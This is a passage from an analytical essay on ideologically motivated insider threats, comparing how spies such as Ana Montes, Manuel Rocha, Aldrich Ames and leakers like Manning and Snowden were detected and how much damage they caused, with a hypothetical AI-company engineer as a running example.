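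Still, the table suggests that money trails seldom start an investigation. Herbig puts financial analysis under "other" and describes it as analysis of a person already under suspicion. An ideological volunteer who gives secrets away avoids the risk seen in the 18 offers to sell information, but still has to contact a recipient, who may be an undercover officer or may report the approach.

Believers also depend on other believers, any of whom can lead investigators to them. Hassan Abujihaad, the American sailor who wrote to jihadist publishers in London, had left the Navy by the time the FBI arrested him. British police had already found the Navy's plans at the home of Babar Ahmad, who ran the publishers' website. In December 2006, the FBI arrested Derrick Shareef, Abujihaad's former roommate, over a plan to attack a shopping mall. Shareef told investigators that when Abujihaad heard of Ahmad's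 arrest in 2004, he cried out "I think this is about me!" and then destroyed his videos and deleted his emails.

Abujihaad's bank account would have revealed nothing, except perhaps that he had bought some videos. He also hid the act well enough to receive an honourable discharge from the Navy. But he had shared his beliefs with a roommate and with publishers whom the authorities were already investigating. Contacts can also expose people who spy for money. The FBI learned about Tai Shen Kuo after finding his name in an address book belonging to another Chinese agent.

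### Ana Montes

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) is the main official study of how Montes avoided detection. The reviewers read more than 250,000 pages and interviewed 78 current and former officials. According to the review, Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, while she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1985 and worked there as an analyst until the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001.

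Montes's sympathies were visible before she joined. According to SPYSCAPE's *True Spies, Episode 158*, Cuban intelligence had asked one of her fellow graduate students to look for promising people with pro-Cuban views, and the student recognised Montes as an obvious candidate. The agency that hired her a year or so later either missed her views or thought them harmless.

At the DIA she became a leading analyst on Cuba, which gave her a good reason to read almost anything about the island. She went through a security reinvestigation in 1991 and kept her job. George Tenet, then deputy director of Central Intelligence, gave her a certificate of distinction. Accounts generally agree that she took no pay from Cuba beyond expenses, so a search of her finances would probably not have exposed her.

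Montes's brother was an FBI agent and her sister worked for the FBI as a Spanish-language analyst. ClearanceJobs exaggerates slightly when it describes them and her colleagues as completely off guard. The FBI's public history of the case says that in 1996 a colleague at the DIA, acting on a gut feeling, told a security officer that Montes might be under Cuban influence. The officer interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away. He remembered her four years later, when he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington.

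The FBI had started with fragments of information about an agent whose name it did not know. Peter Lapp, one of the investigators, told SPYSCAPE that they had to compare these fragments with possible suspects discreetly, to avoid alerting the agent. A Toshiba laptop tied the information to Montes, but making the connection took years, according to ClearanceJobs. Once investigators had a name, they moved quickly, and the inspector general called the rest of the investigation "a model of efficiency and effectiveness".

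Montes hid her beliefs well enough to keep her job for 16 years, but she left some traces of her spying. Investigators needed both the colleague's hunch, which was too weak to justify an arrest, and the fragments, which did not name anyone. A spy who took money could have been just as hard to identify from the same fragments, so much of her success seems due to careful handling and a job that explained her interest in Cuba.

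The review leaves some doubt about how many people noticed something. Senior officials had trouble remembering events from years earlier, and some of the paper records no longer existed. Several of the main conclusions are also blacked out in the published version.

### Manuel Rocha

Rocha went further than Montes and pretended to hold beliefs opposite to his own. Born in Colombia, he became an American citizen in 1978 and joined the State Department in 1981. In the mid-1990s he handled Cuba on the National Security Council staff and then served at the American mission in Havana. He was ambassador to Bolivia from 1999 to 2002.

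An FBI agent's affidavit in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Victor Manuel Rocha* (2023) quotes Rocha as saying that Cuban intelligence had told him to lead a normal life, so he "created the legend of a right-wing person". A legend is the false biography an agent uses as cover. Former colleagues and friends described him as a vocal admirer of Donald Trump, according to The Alpena News' *U.S. diplomat charged for spying on Cuba's behalf* (2023).

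This evidence has limits. Rocha clearly wanted to impress the man he was speaking to, an undercover FBI employee who he thought represented Cuba, and he called what he and the Cubans had done "more than a Grand Slam". His admiration for Trump as a politician can only date from the last years of his career as an agent, so it doesn't show that he had played a conservative since 1981. But he later pleaded guilty to acting as a Cuban agent, and nothing about his public politics would have led anyone to suspect it.

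Official vetting did not expose him either. The affidavit lists false answers in 1981, 1991, 1994 and 1999. In 1994, during a background check for the National Security Council, he told the FBI that he had no contact with Cuban nationals. The Department of Justice sued in 2026 to revoke his citizenship, alleging that he had been a Cuban agent since 1973 and had lied about his beliefs when he became a citizen. Investigators can check an answer about debt against bank records, but they have no comparable record of a person's beliefs.

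A search for unexplained wealth would have been little use after 2002, because Rocha took a series of well-paid jobs in business. His legitimate income could have hidden any payments from Cuba. A senior official who spies for money may therefore be as hard to catch through financial checks as one who spies for ideological reasons.

Rocha thought his discipline came from his beliefs. "When you have the conviction, you have self-discipline," he told the undercover employee. He also said that only betrayal by someone who had met him or knew something could put everything in danger. He seems to have been right, because the FBI had received information that he was a Cuban agent before it contacted him in November 2022, though the affidavit does not say who provided it.

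The undercover employee, calling himself Miguel, sent a message on behalf of "your friends in Havana". Rocha took precautions on the way to their first meeting. He noticed that the message contained a word his real contacts avoided, and wondered whether somebody had betrayed him. But Miguel had also mentioned Rocha's time in Chile, which reassured him, and Rocha went on to describe and celebrate his work for Cuba at length. The prosecution's case rested largely on these recorded conversations.

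Loyalty to a cause may make a retired insider easier to draw out. Rocha came to that meeting 20 years after leaving the State Department, which someone who had spied only for money might not have done. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers also came to a meeting after another supposed Cuban officer approached Kendall in 2009. Two cases can't establish this, and undercover operations also catch plenty of people who want money. In both cases, the FBI had to suspect the spies before it could set up the approach.

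### What colleagues notice

Montes and Rocha were unusually successful, and the wider record contains many more careless people. In 21 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, the insider told somebody outside the plot what they were doing. Ten told friends, nine colleagues, three relatives and three people they had met online, with some telling people in more than one of these groups. In 32 cases, someone noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those the witness reported it.

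These figures count against the idea that insiders generally leave no sign, but they are less useful for comparing motives because the researchers did not break them down that way. Ideology was a motive for 25 of the 83 people. The published totals are consistent with about six of those 25 confiding in others, which would be the same rate as everyone else. They are also consistent with none of the 25 doing so, in which case the rate among the other 58 was 36% and ideological insiders were much more discreet.

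The true share of insiders who let something slip could also be lower than these figures suggest. Everyone in the study had been caught, and a colleague's report is one way of getting caught, so insiders who said nothing and alarmed nobody are probably under-represented. After an arrest, journalists also look for people who noticed something odd. But the true share could instead be higher, because the researchers relied on incomplete public sources and some warnings may never have become public.

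Colleagues may notice an insider's views but not report them. Herbig describes focus groups in which PERSEREC's staff asked why so few employees reported their colleagues. The participants said they would overcome their reluctance if the behaviour was serious and clearly related to security, such as keeping classified papers at home. An opinion about Cuba is not clearly related to security. Dana's colleagues might report her for carrying a company hard drive to her car but not for her views on open research, even if they thought those views extreme.

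Sims (2015) studied 11 well-known American cases in her master's thesis, *Unauthorized Disclosure*, and recommended that managers watch for slight changes in an employee's attitude, performance and personality. She found that 10 of the 11 people were disgruntled, but her category of disgruntlement also includes ideology, disillusionment and loyalty, so the figure does not show that ideological insiders also had a grievance a manager could have noticed. Herbig's coders found reports of radically different behaviour before or during the spying for only 29 of 209 people (14%), a minimum because some information was missing.

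Watching for change works badly for someone who arrives already committed. Montes was working for Cuba before her first day at the DIA. If the government's allegation about 1973 is right, Rocha had been a Cuban agent for eight years when he joined the State Department. Their colleagues had no earlier period of loyalty to compare with their later behaviour. Such cases seem to be rare, though. Jaros and colleagues found evidence that only nine of the 83 people they studied had sought a particular job in order to take material, and The Strategist's *Last of the ‘true believers’ or harbinger?* (2024) likewise contrasts Montes with most spies, who tend to start mid-career.

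Colleagues have more to notice when an employee adopts a cause after several years in the job. They may see the person make new friends, read different things and start arguments they never used to start. However, colleagues cannot easily tell whether these changes are the beginning of a betrayal or an ordinary change of mind.

### Leakers and saboteurs

Detection means something different when the insider wants people to know about the act. Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning both acted at least partly from conviction, and neither was hard to identify. Snowden publicly identified himself as the source of the NSA documents within days of the first newspaper stories. Manning confided in a stranger online, who told the authorities.

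By then the employer had already lost the documents. A leaker who needs secrecy only until the story appears is easy to catch but hard to stop in time, so counting arrests would overstate how well the security system worked.

An insider who commits sabotage for ideological reasons may announce it as a protest, or may need to keep it secret for years if the damage depends on nobody finding it. Ideological belief doesn't make saboteurs more technically skilled or remove the traces they leave on an employer's systems.

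### Open belief as a warning sign

An openly stated belief can help an employer predict betrayal only if people who later betray their employer express that belief more often than their colleagues do. If they express it less often, employees who state it openly are less likely to betray their employer than those who don't.

Jaros and colleagues found that 19 of the 83 people (23%) had said or done something that showed allegiance to another country. These signs were more than twice as common as unexplained affluence. But the study had no comparison group of loyal employees, so it can't show how much an employer should infer from such signs. Some of the 19 may have done something drastic, such as planning to defect, which very few loyal employees do. Criticism of American policy is far more common and probably a much weaker sign.

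Rocha's case suggests that outspoken people may even be a lower risk, since a disciplined agent has good reason to keep quiet or argue for the other side. But Rocha adopted his cover on instructions from an intelligence service. An insider without a handler has nobody to suggest a cover, and may have talked freely about the belief for years before considering anything illegal, by which time it is too late to hide it. Going quiet could look suspicious, though people also stop arguing because they have changed their minds or are tired of the subject.

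What a person says about acting on a belief is probably more informative than the belief itself. Herbig quotes a 2010 US Army regulation that lists expressing an "ideological obligation to engage in unlawful violence" as one sign of extremist activity. This is much narrower than holding an extreme opinion, because it concerns what the person thinks they must do.

The same distinction applies to Dana. If she says that AI research should be open, she is expressing a view many loyal engineers share. If she says that somebody ought to take the weights because the company will never publish them, she has begun to put the belief above her duty to her employer. Even then, she may only be venting. Screening people for their beliefs would raise many false alarms, and if the company punished Dana for the first remark, she would also learn to keep the second to herself.

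## Whether ideological insiders do more damage

The damage an insider does is the loss to the organisation, or to the people it protects, compared with what would have happened if the insider had not acted. If Dana gives her company's model weights to a rival that would have built an equally good model a month later, the company has lost a month's lead, even if the weights took years of work to produce.

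The size of the loss depends on what the insider can reach, how long they remain active, who receives the material, and whether they copy things or break them. A fair test would compare insiders who are alike in all these respects but differ in motive. The published research falls far short of this. Herbig compares how many people passed information and what punishment they received, but her tables don't measure the harm they did.

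### Secret assessments and interested witnesses

Governments assess the damage after a serious case but rarely publish the details. Deutch (1995), then director of central intelligence, described the harm done by Aldrich Ames in three short points in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, and gave the full findings to Congress's intelligence committees and other agencies. Even officials with clearances can't always read reports on other agencies' cases. While reviewing the Montes case, staff at the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General repeatedly asked to see the Justice Department's classified report on Robert Hanssen but never got it.

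Official assessments may also measure how much information an insider put at risk rather than how much harm resulted. The one on Montes, completed in January 2005, was meant to identify information that she had "put at risk and possibly compromised". A government needs to know this so that it can warn people and change its methods. But an analyst with access to almost everything puts nearly all of it at risk, even if she passes on only a fraction.

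The people who estimate the damage usually have a stake in the estimate. Prosecutors seeking a long sentence benefit from a high figure, as do agencies seeking a bigger security budget. An agency that failed to catch a spy for years may prefer a low figure. Defendants usually play down the harm, as Ben-Ami Kadish did in court, but those whose plea deals require cooperation have reason to admit a lot.

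Foreign services also mislead investigators about the cause of a loss. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), a KGB officer told the CIA in June 1988 that five of the cases Ames had betrayed failed because the sources or their CIA officers made mistakes. By then the CIA had concluded that it had lost 16 agents in 1985 and 1986. One possible culprit was Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who had defected to Moscow. He had certainly known about three of the cases and might have known about seven more, but could not have betrayed the other six. Until investigators identified Ames, a reasonable estimate of the damage Howard did could have been more than three times too high.

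### How access can look like ideology

Suppose that motive makes no difference at all to damage. An insider with high access always does 10 units of harm and an insider with low access always does one. A researcher then collects ten ideological cases and ten cases of people who wanted money:

| Motive | People with high access | People with low access | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 6 | 4 | 6.4 units |
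| Money | 2 | 8 | 2.8 units |

Ideological insiders do more than twice as much damage on average as other insiders, but only because more of them have jobs with greater access. Among insiders with the same access, the difference disappears.

Real samples could easily have this imbalance, since many of the Americans who spied for money in the 1980s were junior servicemen, while Cuba's professional recruiters could choose believers with good prospects. The best-remembered ideological spies are also the ones who reached important posts, which adds to the problem.

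Job titles are a poor measure of access. In *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams examined ten spies and found that their level of authority did not directly match the severity of the consequences of their spying. One of them was the valet Elyesa Bazna, who gave Germany thousands of classified British documents. He had no authority over anyone, but the ambassador he worked for kept secret papers at home.

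Ames's career shows the effect of access more directly, because his motive stayed much the same while his job changed. In 1983 the CIA made him head of a counterintelligence branch, where he could learn about all the agency's operations involving Soviet intelligence officers. He made his worst disclosures two years later. By 1992 the agency had moved him to its counternarcotics centre. He was still asking Moscow for cash, but he had less to offer. "My lack of access frustrates me," he wrote to his handlers. The move reduced the harm but didn't end it, because he could still tell them about CIA operations in Moscow and plans to recruit Russian officials.

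Comparing people with equal access can also hide a real effect of belief. If Dana joins an AI company because she wants to steal its weights for a cause, her belief led to her access, so a researcher who adjusts for access would leave out part of the harm her belief causes. Montes may be such a case, since she was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, but few of the insiders Jaros and colleagues studied had sought a job in order to take material.

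### Ames, Hanssen and Walker

Ames spied mainly for money, and the losses he caused are the best documented of any American case. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General attributes the execution of at least ten CIA and FBI sources to information he disclosed. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the Senate committee concluded he had done more damage than any other spy in the CIA's history.

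Deutch adds two less visible losses. Ames told Moscow how the CIA found and handled its agents, which made it harder to collect intelligence in other countries. Moscow also knew who the agents were, so it could use some of them to feed the United States selected information. With fewer reliable sources, Washington had a poorer understanding, for example, of how far Russian military technology had declined and of Mikhail Gorbachev's relations with Communist hard-liners, according to later disclosures by Deutch reported in the Los Angeles Times (1995).

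Ames shared the blame for the false information with CIA managers. Deutch found that the CIA had passed on sensitive reports from sources it knew or suspected the KGB controlled, without warning the officials who read them. A complete account would divide that part of the damage between Ames and the managers, but there is no obvious way to do this.

According to Deutch, Ames betrayed the most valuable agents in a single disclosure. The rest of his nine years of spying added to the harm, but an arrest in 1986 would have come too late for many of those agents. So even if ideological insiders persist longer, the damage they do need not increase in proportion.

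Hanssen spied on and off from November 1979 until February 2001, two months before he had to retire, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). The review lists American strategies for nuclear war, developments in weapons technology and active espionage cases among the things he gave away. He also faced charges of betraying dozens of spies and informants, at least three of whom were executed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Still at Risk to Infiltration, Investigators Say* (2003).

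Adding the three deaths attributed to Hanssen to the ten attributed to Ames would count some deaths twice. Ames and Hanssen each gave Moscow the names of Valery Martynov and Sergei Motorin, Soviet officers in Washington who secretly helped the FBI and were later executed by the Soviet authorities. If Ames's information was enough to condemn them, Hanssen's may have made no difference to their fate, though his betrayal was just as bad morally.

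John Walker's case raises a different difficulty, because the harm he made possible was much greater than the harm that followed. Camp and Williams say that he helped the Soviet Union decrypt more than a million naval messages. This would have been most valuable to Soviet commanders in a war, when they could have used it to find and attack American ships, but that war never happened. Someone deciding how to protect naval codes should count both the risk and the outcome, but a comparison of spies can't use the worst possible outcome for Montes and the actual outcome for Walker.

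These three cases show that believers aren't the only insiders who do enormous damage. But they are among the worst cases in a large group, so they can't establish that spies who want money do more damage than believers. Money was the strong motive of 102 people in Herbig's data, many of whom passed nothing.

### Montes

Montes, who spied unpaid, is a natural comparison with Ames because both worked for intelligence agencies for many years. She admitted giving Cuba the names of four American undercover officers. Michelle Van Cleave, who headed the office responsible for the damage assessment, told Congress in 2012 that Montes had compromised every American programme for collecting intelligence on Cuba. Van Cleave also thought it likely that information from Montes had contributed to deaths in Latin America.

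The suspicion about deaths centres on Gregory Fronius, an American Special Forces sergeant whom guerrillas killed at a base in El Salvador in 1987. Montes had visited the base a few weeks before the attack. The timing is suggestive, but no public evidence shows that the guerrillas used information she passed on. By contrast, the link between Ames and the executions is well established.

Unlike Walker, Montes could also do harm without passing on any documents, by misleading the government in her analysis. She was her agency's senior analyst on Cuba, and Camp and Williams note that her work went to people at the highest levels of government. But this opportunity also came from her job, and an equally senior analyst who spied for money would have had it too.

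On the public record, then, Ames did more damage than Montes. Most of the difference probably comes from what each of them knew and who received it. Ames could identify Soviet citizens whom Moscow was able to arrest and shoot, while the four officers Montes named were Americans. A convinced Communist in Ames's job could have handed over the same list without being paid.

### Manning and Snowden

What counts as damage is more controversial for leaks, because a leak can harm an agency and benefit the public it serves. Herbig's report includes leaks among the offenses that cause "grave damage", but it gives no estimate of the damage each leaker did or of any benefit to the public.

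In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 diplomatic cables. Officials said the leak exposed people who had helped American forces and would make foreign officials less willing to talk. Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American military officer, suggested that WikiLeaks might already be responsible for deaths.

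Later evidence pointed to less harm than that warning had suggested. At Manning's sentencing hearing in 2013, Robert Carr, the retired general who had led the Pentagon's review, could not identify anyone who had been killed for being named in the files. Robert Gates, who was defense secretary when the cables came out, had described the consequences for foreign policy as fairly modest. The leak may still have caused harm short of death, since outsiders would not see the loss if an informant fled or stopped talking.

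Manning's defenders point to what the public learned. The files included a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees, and the Iraq reports recorded civilian deaths that earlier public counts had missed. It is harder to support the claim, made by some people, that the cables helped start the Tunisian uprising by describing corruption in the president's family. Tunisians already knew about the corruption, and the protests began after a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire.

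The damage Edward Snowden did is disputed in a similar way, with larger consequences on both sides. In 2016 the House intelligence committee accused him of removing about 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, and of doing tremendous damage to national security. Snowden disputes the committee's account, and his defenders say he gave journalists far fewer documents. Like the remit of the Montes assessment, the number of documents removed measures exposure rather than damage, and the evidence of specific losses remains largely secret.

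The one clear result of his disclosures was to reveal that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress then ended it in that form. A government oversight board had already looked for a case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation and found none, so losing it probably did little damage.

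Other effects are harder to classify. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said Snowden's leaks had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. An eavesdropping agency would call that damage, but encryption also protects ordinary people's messages from thieves and foreign governments.

The best case against Snowden is that he could have exposed the telephone programme with a small fraction of what he took. A few documents provided much of the benefit, but he also took files about foreign intelligence, which created much of the risk. The same objection applies to Manning's bulk release. It suggests that a leaker's choice of documents matters at least as much as the sincerity of their beliefs, though it doesn't settle whether either of them did more harm than good.

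Leakers are also difficult to rank against spies, because a public leak reaches every hostile government at once, but the owner learns what was taken. By contrast, the CIA spent years working out why its Soviet agents were disappearing, and Ames, who had betrayed many of them, kept his access for most of that time.

### Insiders who want the work to stop

A stronger reason to expect more damage from ideological insiders is that they may want the organisation to fail, whereas a paid agent needs it to keep running. If Dana sells her company's new designs every month, she depends on the company to keep producing them and on her manager to keep employing her. But if she thinks the company's work is evil, she wants the company to collapse. She can then consider destroying the company's model weights, or publishing everything and losing her job, either of which would end a paid agent's income.

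The argument holds for some believers but not all. Montes needed the Defense Intelligence Agency to keep producing secrets just as much as Ames needed the CIA to, because the Cuban intelligence service she spied for wanted a steady supply. A paid agent's dependence on his employer also protects only the employer. The CIA's Soviet sources died, but the agency survived their loss and kept paying Ames's salary.

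Rodney Wilkinson was the kind of believer this argument is about. He was a former South African fencing champion who opposed nuclear power. In the late 1970s he took a job as a draughtsman with a contractor at Koeberg, a nuclear power station being built near Cape Town. Van Wyk (2015), in *Nuclear terrorism in Africa*, reports that nobody checked his background. A check would have revealed that he had deserted from the army during South Africa's invasion of Angola and wrecked an armoured truck in the process.

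After he had spent 18 months at the site, his girlfriend, Heather Gray, persuaded him to steal a set of building plans. The couple took the plans to Zimbabwe and offered them to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting white minority rule. The ANC suspected a trap, so it investigated Wilkinson and had Soviet and Western scientists examine the plans. It then asked him to carry out the attack himself.

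Wilkinson went back to his job. Once a month he travelled to Swaziland to discuss targets with Aboobaker Ismail, an ANC commander, pretending the trips were romantic weekends. He collected four limpet mines from a hiding place in the Karoo, a remote inland region. He smuggled them through the perimeter fence and kept them in his desk drawer. On 17 December 1982 he set them with 24-hour fuses and left the country. The mines exploded over the next two days at the two reactors and under the control rooms.

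Estimates at the time put the damage at 450 to 500 million rand and the delay at up to ten months. In 1999 South African reports gave the delay as 18 months. American intelligence had expected repairs to take three to six months. Even for a bombing with a visible result, estimates of lost time differ several-fold, partly because some cover only the repair of equipment and others cover the delay in opening the power station.

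The attack is good evidence that belief can lead an insider to sabotage. South Africa's Truth Commission (1999) called it "clearly politically motivated" when it granted Wilkinson amnesty. Applicants had to show a political objective, so his own account needs some caution, but he had offered the stolen plans to the ANC years before amnesty was available. The case also lets us compare copying secrets with sabotage by the same insider with the same beliefs. There is no sign that the theft of the plans did the power station measurable harm until someone used them for an attack.

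Wilkinson's cause also limited the damage. The ANC planned the operation to avoid deaths and radioactive fallout, according to the Mail & Guardian (1995). Wilkinson set the mines to explode when the plant would be empty, and van Wyk notes that the uranium fuel stored at the site was out of their reach. The ANC wanted a propaganda victory and hoped to govern the country, so contaminating Cape Town would have defeated its purpose. Another doctrine, such as Hassan Abujihaad's belief in violent jihad, might not limit the damage in this way.

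The Center for Public Integrity's *South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero* describes the Koeberg bombing as one of the most successful terror attacks on any nuclear plant, but adds that many South Africans still revere the people who fought apartheid in this way. However people judge it, the bombing cost the power company hundreds of millions of rand. Saboteurs and their backers may also exaggerate what they have achieved. Earlier in 1982, the ANC had claimed responsibility for a fire at Koeberg, but the plant's management rejected the claim.

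### Sabotage without a cause

Resentful employees can want their employer's work to stop without having any ideology. In *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage*, Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) define sabotage of computer systems by the insider's wish to harm an organisation or a person in it. They found that stressful events, including punishment at work, contributed to most of the sabotage and spying cases they examined, and they conclude that the two crimes are variations on the same behaviour. That may be true of how people come to commit them, but an insider who wants revenge doesn't share a paid agent's interest in keeping the employer in business.

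Timothy Lloyd, a network administrator at the New Jersey manufacturer Omega Engineering, lost his job in July 1996. Three weeks later, a program he had left on the company's system deleted the software that ran its production machines. Omega put its losses at more than $10 million. The Koeberg bombing cost many times as much, but a nuclear power station is also worth far more than one manufacturer's software, so comparing the two sums would confuse the effect of motive with the effect of access.

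In 2014, a saboteur drained the lubricating oil from the turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear plant, and the reactor stayed shut for more than four months. The case would be a better match for Koeberg if anyone knew who was responsible, but Camp and Williams note that investigators never identified the perpetrator. It may have been an activist or an employee with a grudge. As long as such cases remain unsolved, any comparison of saboteurs by motive will leave out some of the most capable ones.

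Insider acts that kill many people don't require an ideological motive either. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the airline Germanwings, locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. Investigators attributed the crash to his mental illness.

### Average damage and the worst cases

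Nobody can say from the public evidence whether ideological insiders do more damage on average than other insiders. Better records would help less than one might expect, because a few people do so much of the harm. If nine insiders in a group each do one unit of damage and a tenth does 1,000, the group's average is about 101. Moving the tenth to another category cuts that average to 1, and researchers disagree about the motives of spies as important as Hanssen. The typical insider, ideological or not, probably does little harm, since many fail before they pass on anything.

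In the worst espionage cases, people who wanted money have done at least as much proven damage as believers, and access explains the damage better than motive does. Motive matters more in sabotage and mass disclosure, because a paid agent usually has a reason to avoid them and a believer may not. An employer that wants to prevent the worst outcome should therefore worry less about whether employees have a cause than about whether they want its work to end, as someone with a grudge but no cause also might.

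## Why most people who share a cause never betray their employer

Most people who think their employer's work is wrong never harm it. They argue with colleagues, give money to campaigners, look for another job, or decide that they need the salary. Suppose 300 of Dana's colleagues agree with her that AI research should belong to everyone, and one of them might steal the company's model weights. The belief alone can't explain why that person might act when the other 299 would not. Psychologists who study espionage have mostly looked for the explanation in the person's character and troubles, and in how the employer handles them.

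### Personality, crisis and opportunity

Wilder thinks people start to spy when a dysfunctional personality, an acute personal crisis and an easy opportunity coincide. By dysfunction she means traits such as thrill-seeking, a sense of entitlement or a desire for power, especially in someone without the calm temperament or sense of responsibility that might keep those traits in check. The crisis causes so much distress that espionage looks like a sensible way out, or the only one. Opportunity requires access to secrets and a customer who wants them.

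To see why this combination would be rare, suppose that one believer in ten has such a personality, one in ten is in crisis and one in ten has an easy opportunity. With these invented figures, only one believer in 1,000 would meet all three conditions if the conditions were independent. Wilder thinks they are linked, though. People with difficult personalities tend to lose more jobs and have more trouble with money and family, and the strain aggravates their worst traits. A recruiter who notices may deliberately deepen the crisis. The share of believers who meet all three conditions would then be higher than one in 1,000, but still a small minority.

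Wilder applies this account only to spies who act mainly out of self-interest. She sets apart "a few heroic people" who would rather not spy but feel morally compelled to. Some ideological insiders presumably belong to that group, so her three conditions may not apply to them.

### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a sequence that can turn a troubled employee into a dangerous one. The employee arrives with predispositions, such as a drinking problem, poor social skills, a record of breaking rules or contacts among the employer's adversaries. Stress follows, perhaps from a death, a debt or a bad performance review. The employee then starts to behave in ways that worry other people, and the employer either ignores this or responds so badly that the risk increases.

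In their example of a bad response, a company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring senior executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company. He said that the rude and angry way security staff had treated him motivated the attack.

Shaw and Sellers say that risk increases as these factors accumulate, that very few employees have all of them, and that good management can take someone off the path. Belief has only a small place in the scheme, mostly through a person's contacts and travel, which might show sympathy for an adversary. Someone who holds a radical opinion but has no other predisposition and no unusual stress has hardly started down the path.

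Chelsea Manning, who acted at least partly from conviction, fits the sequence closely. She had long-standing psychological difficulties and links to hackers before she joined the Army. Her family had broken up, and she had been bullied and had lost jobs. In the Army she posted a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube and reacted violently to criticism of her performance. The Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and a psychological adviser's warning against deploying her. After demoting her and planning her discharge, it took away her weapon but left her with access to classified information.

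### Project Slammer

Project Slammer was an American intelligence programme that interviewed convicted spies in prison. Wilder dates it to 1983, while Charney and Irvin present it as a result of the Stilwell Commission, which reported in 1985. The researchers began with 30 spies who agreed to long interviews and hours of psychological testing, and the total eventually passed 40. They also asked people who had known the spies how each had seemed at the time.

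According to Charney and Irvin's summary of the interim report of April 1990, the spies saw themselves as special and deserving but were dissatisfied with their situation. They thought security rules didn't apply to them, they had no easier option than espionage, and it had no real victims. Once they had started, they reassured themselves by mocking how easy the security system was to fool. The excitement wore off and the stress grew, but they feared punishment if they tried to get out. They did not think of themselves as traitors and showed no remorse until after their arrest.

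David Charney's theory is that an intolerable sense of personal failure drives every insider spy. This is compatible with these findings, since people who think they are exceptional may see an ordinary career as a failure. It might also explain why so few believers act, if most of Dana's colleagues don't feel they have failed. But his evidence is thin, and many people who feel like failures stay loyal.

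The prisoners' accounts are also open to doubt, because someone serving a long sentence has a strong reason to remember having no choice. The most useful finding for employers is probably that spies usually did not consider espionage until they already held a position of trust, which suggests that many were not hiding a plan to spy when they applied for the job.

### Crises in the PERSEREC data

According to Herbig, a personal problem grows into a crisis over several months, and then a smaller event triggers the person to act. She takes the idea of a trigger from Terry Thompson, a CIA research psychologist. In her example, the trigger is another lawyer's bill, sent to someone who is going through an expensive divorce and has been thinking about espionage for a while.

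PERSEREC's coders looked for such problems in the lives of all 209 Americans in the database. These are some of the background problems they found in the six months before the spying began. One person can appear in several rows:

| Problem | People | Share of the 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Started an affair | 20 | 10% |
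| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Moved to a new place | 13 | 6% |
| New engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
| Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |

Immediate triggers were rarer. The coders found a sudden financial crisis in 16 cases, a conflict at work or with another person in 16, a separation or divorce in five and a threat to the person or their family in two. These cases cover at most 39 people, so at least 170 of the 209 (81%) have no trigger on record.

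Herbig warns that much of the information is missing, and a newspaper may well have failed to mention a lawyer's bill. She would have preferred to interview every offender using the same questions. The low figures therefore don't show that most spies had no crisis, but they are poor support for the claim that a crisis is necessary. Debt is by far the most common problem, as one would expect in a group whose leading motive is money. Herbig doesn't report separate figures for people with divided loyalties, so we can't tell from her data whether believers had fewer crises.

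Of the 29 people whose behaviour changed radically, seven changed only before they began spying, nine changed both before and during the spying, and 13 changed only once they were spying. Any change a colleague noticed in those 13 would have been a result of the espionage rather than a cause of it.

### Ana Montes on the critical path

Montes is harder to fit to the critical path than Manning, though her predispositions are easy to find. According to The Tico Times' *A most dangerous spy*, a reprint of a Washington Post profile, her father beat his children with a belt. In a secret psychological profile, the CIA concluded that this childhood made her "intolerant of power differentials" and keen to retaliate against authoritarian figures. During a student year in Spain, she befriended a left-wing Argentine who told her about American support for repressive governments. Shaw and Sellers also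 point to that year abroad and to her summers in Puerto Rico, where her father campaigned for independence.

Montes's sister Lucy grew up with the same father and also remembers him beating them with a belt. Yet Lucy helped the FBI to expose a ring of Cuban spies, one of their brothers also worked for the FBI, and the other ran a delicatessen. The childhood may still have mattered to Montes, because people in one family can react very differently to the same treatment, but it clearly wasn't enough by itself to make her a spy.

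Ana Montes's case shows little sign of the next stage, stress. When Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, she had a top-secret clearance at the Justice Department, supervisors who admired her and a place on a master's course at Johns Hopkins University. She hated the Reagan administration's support for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, but that was a political grievance, not a personal crisis. "I hadn't thought about actually doing anything until I was propositioned," she later told investigators. By her account, the Cubans appealed to her conviction that she was doing right. The DoD Office of Inspector General headed its account of the recruitment "Moral Imperatives Justify Treason". The CIA's psychologists thought the Cubans had also flattered her narcissism.

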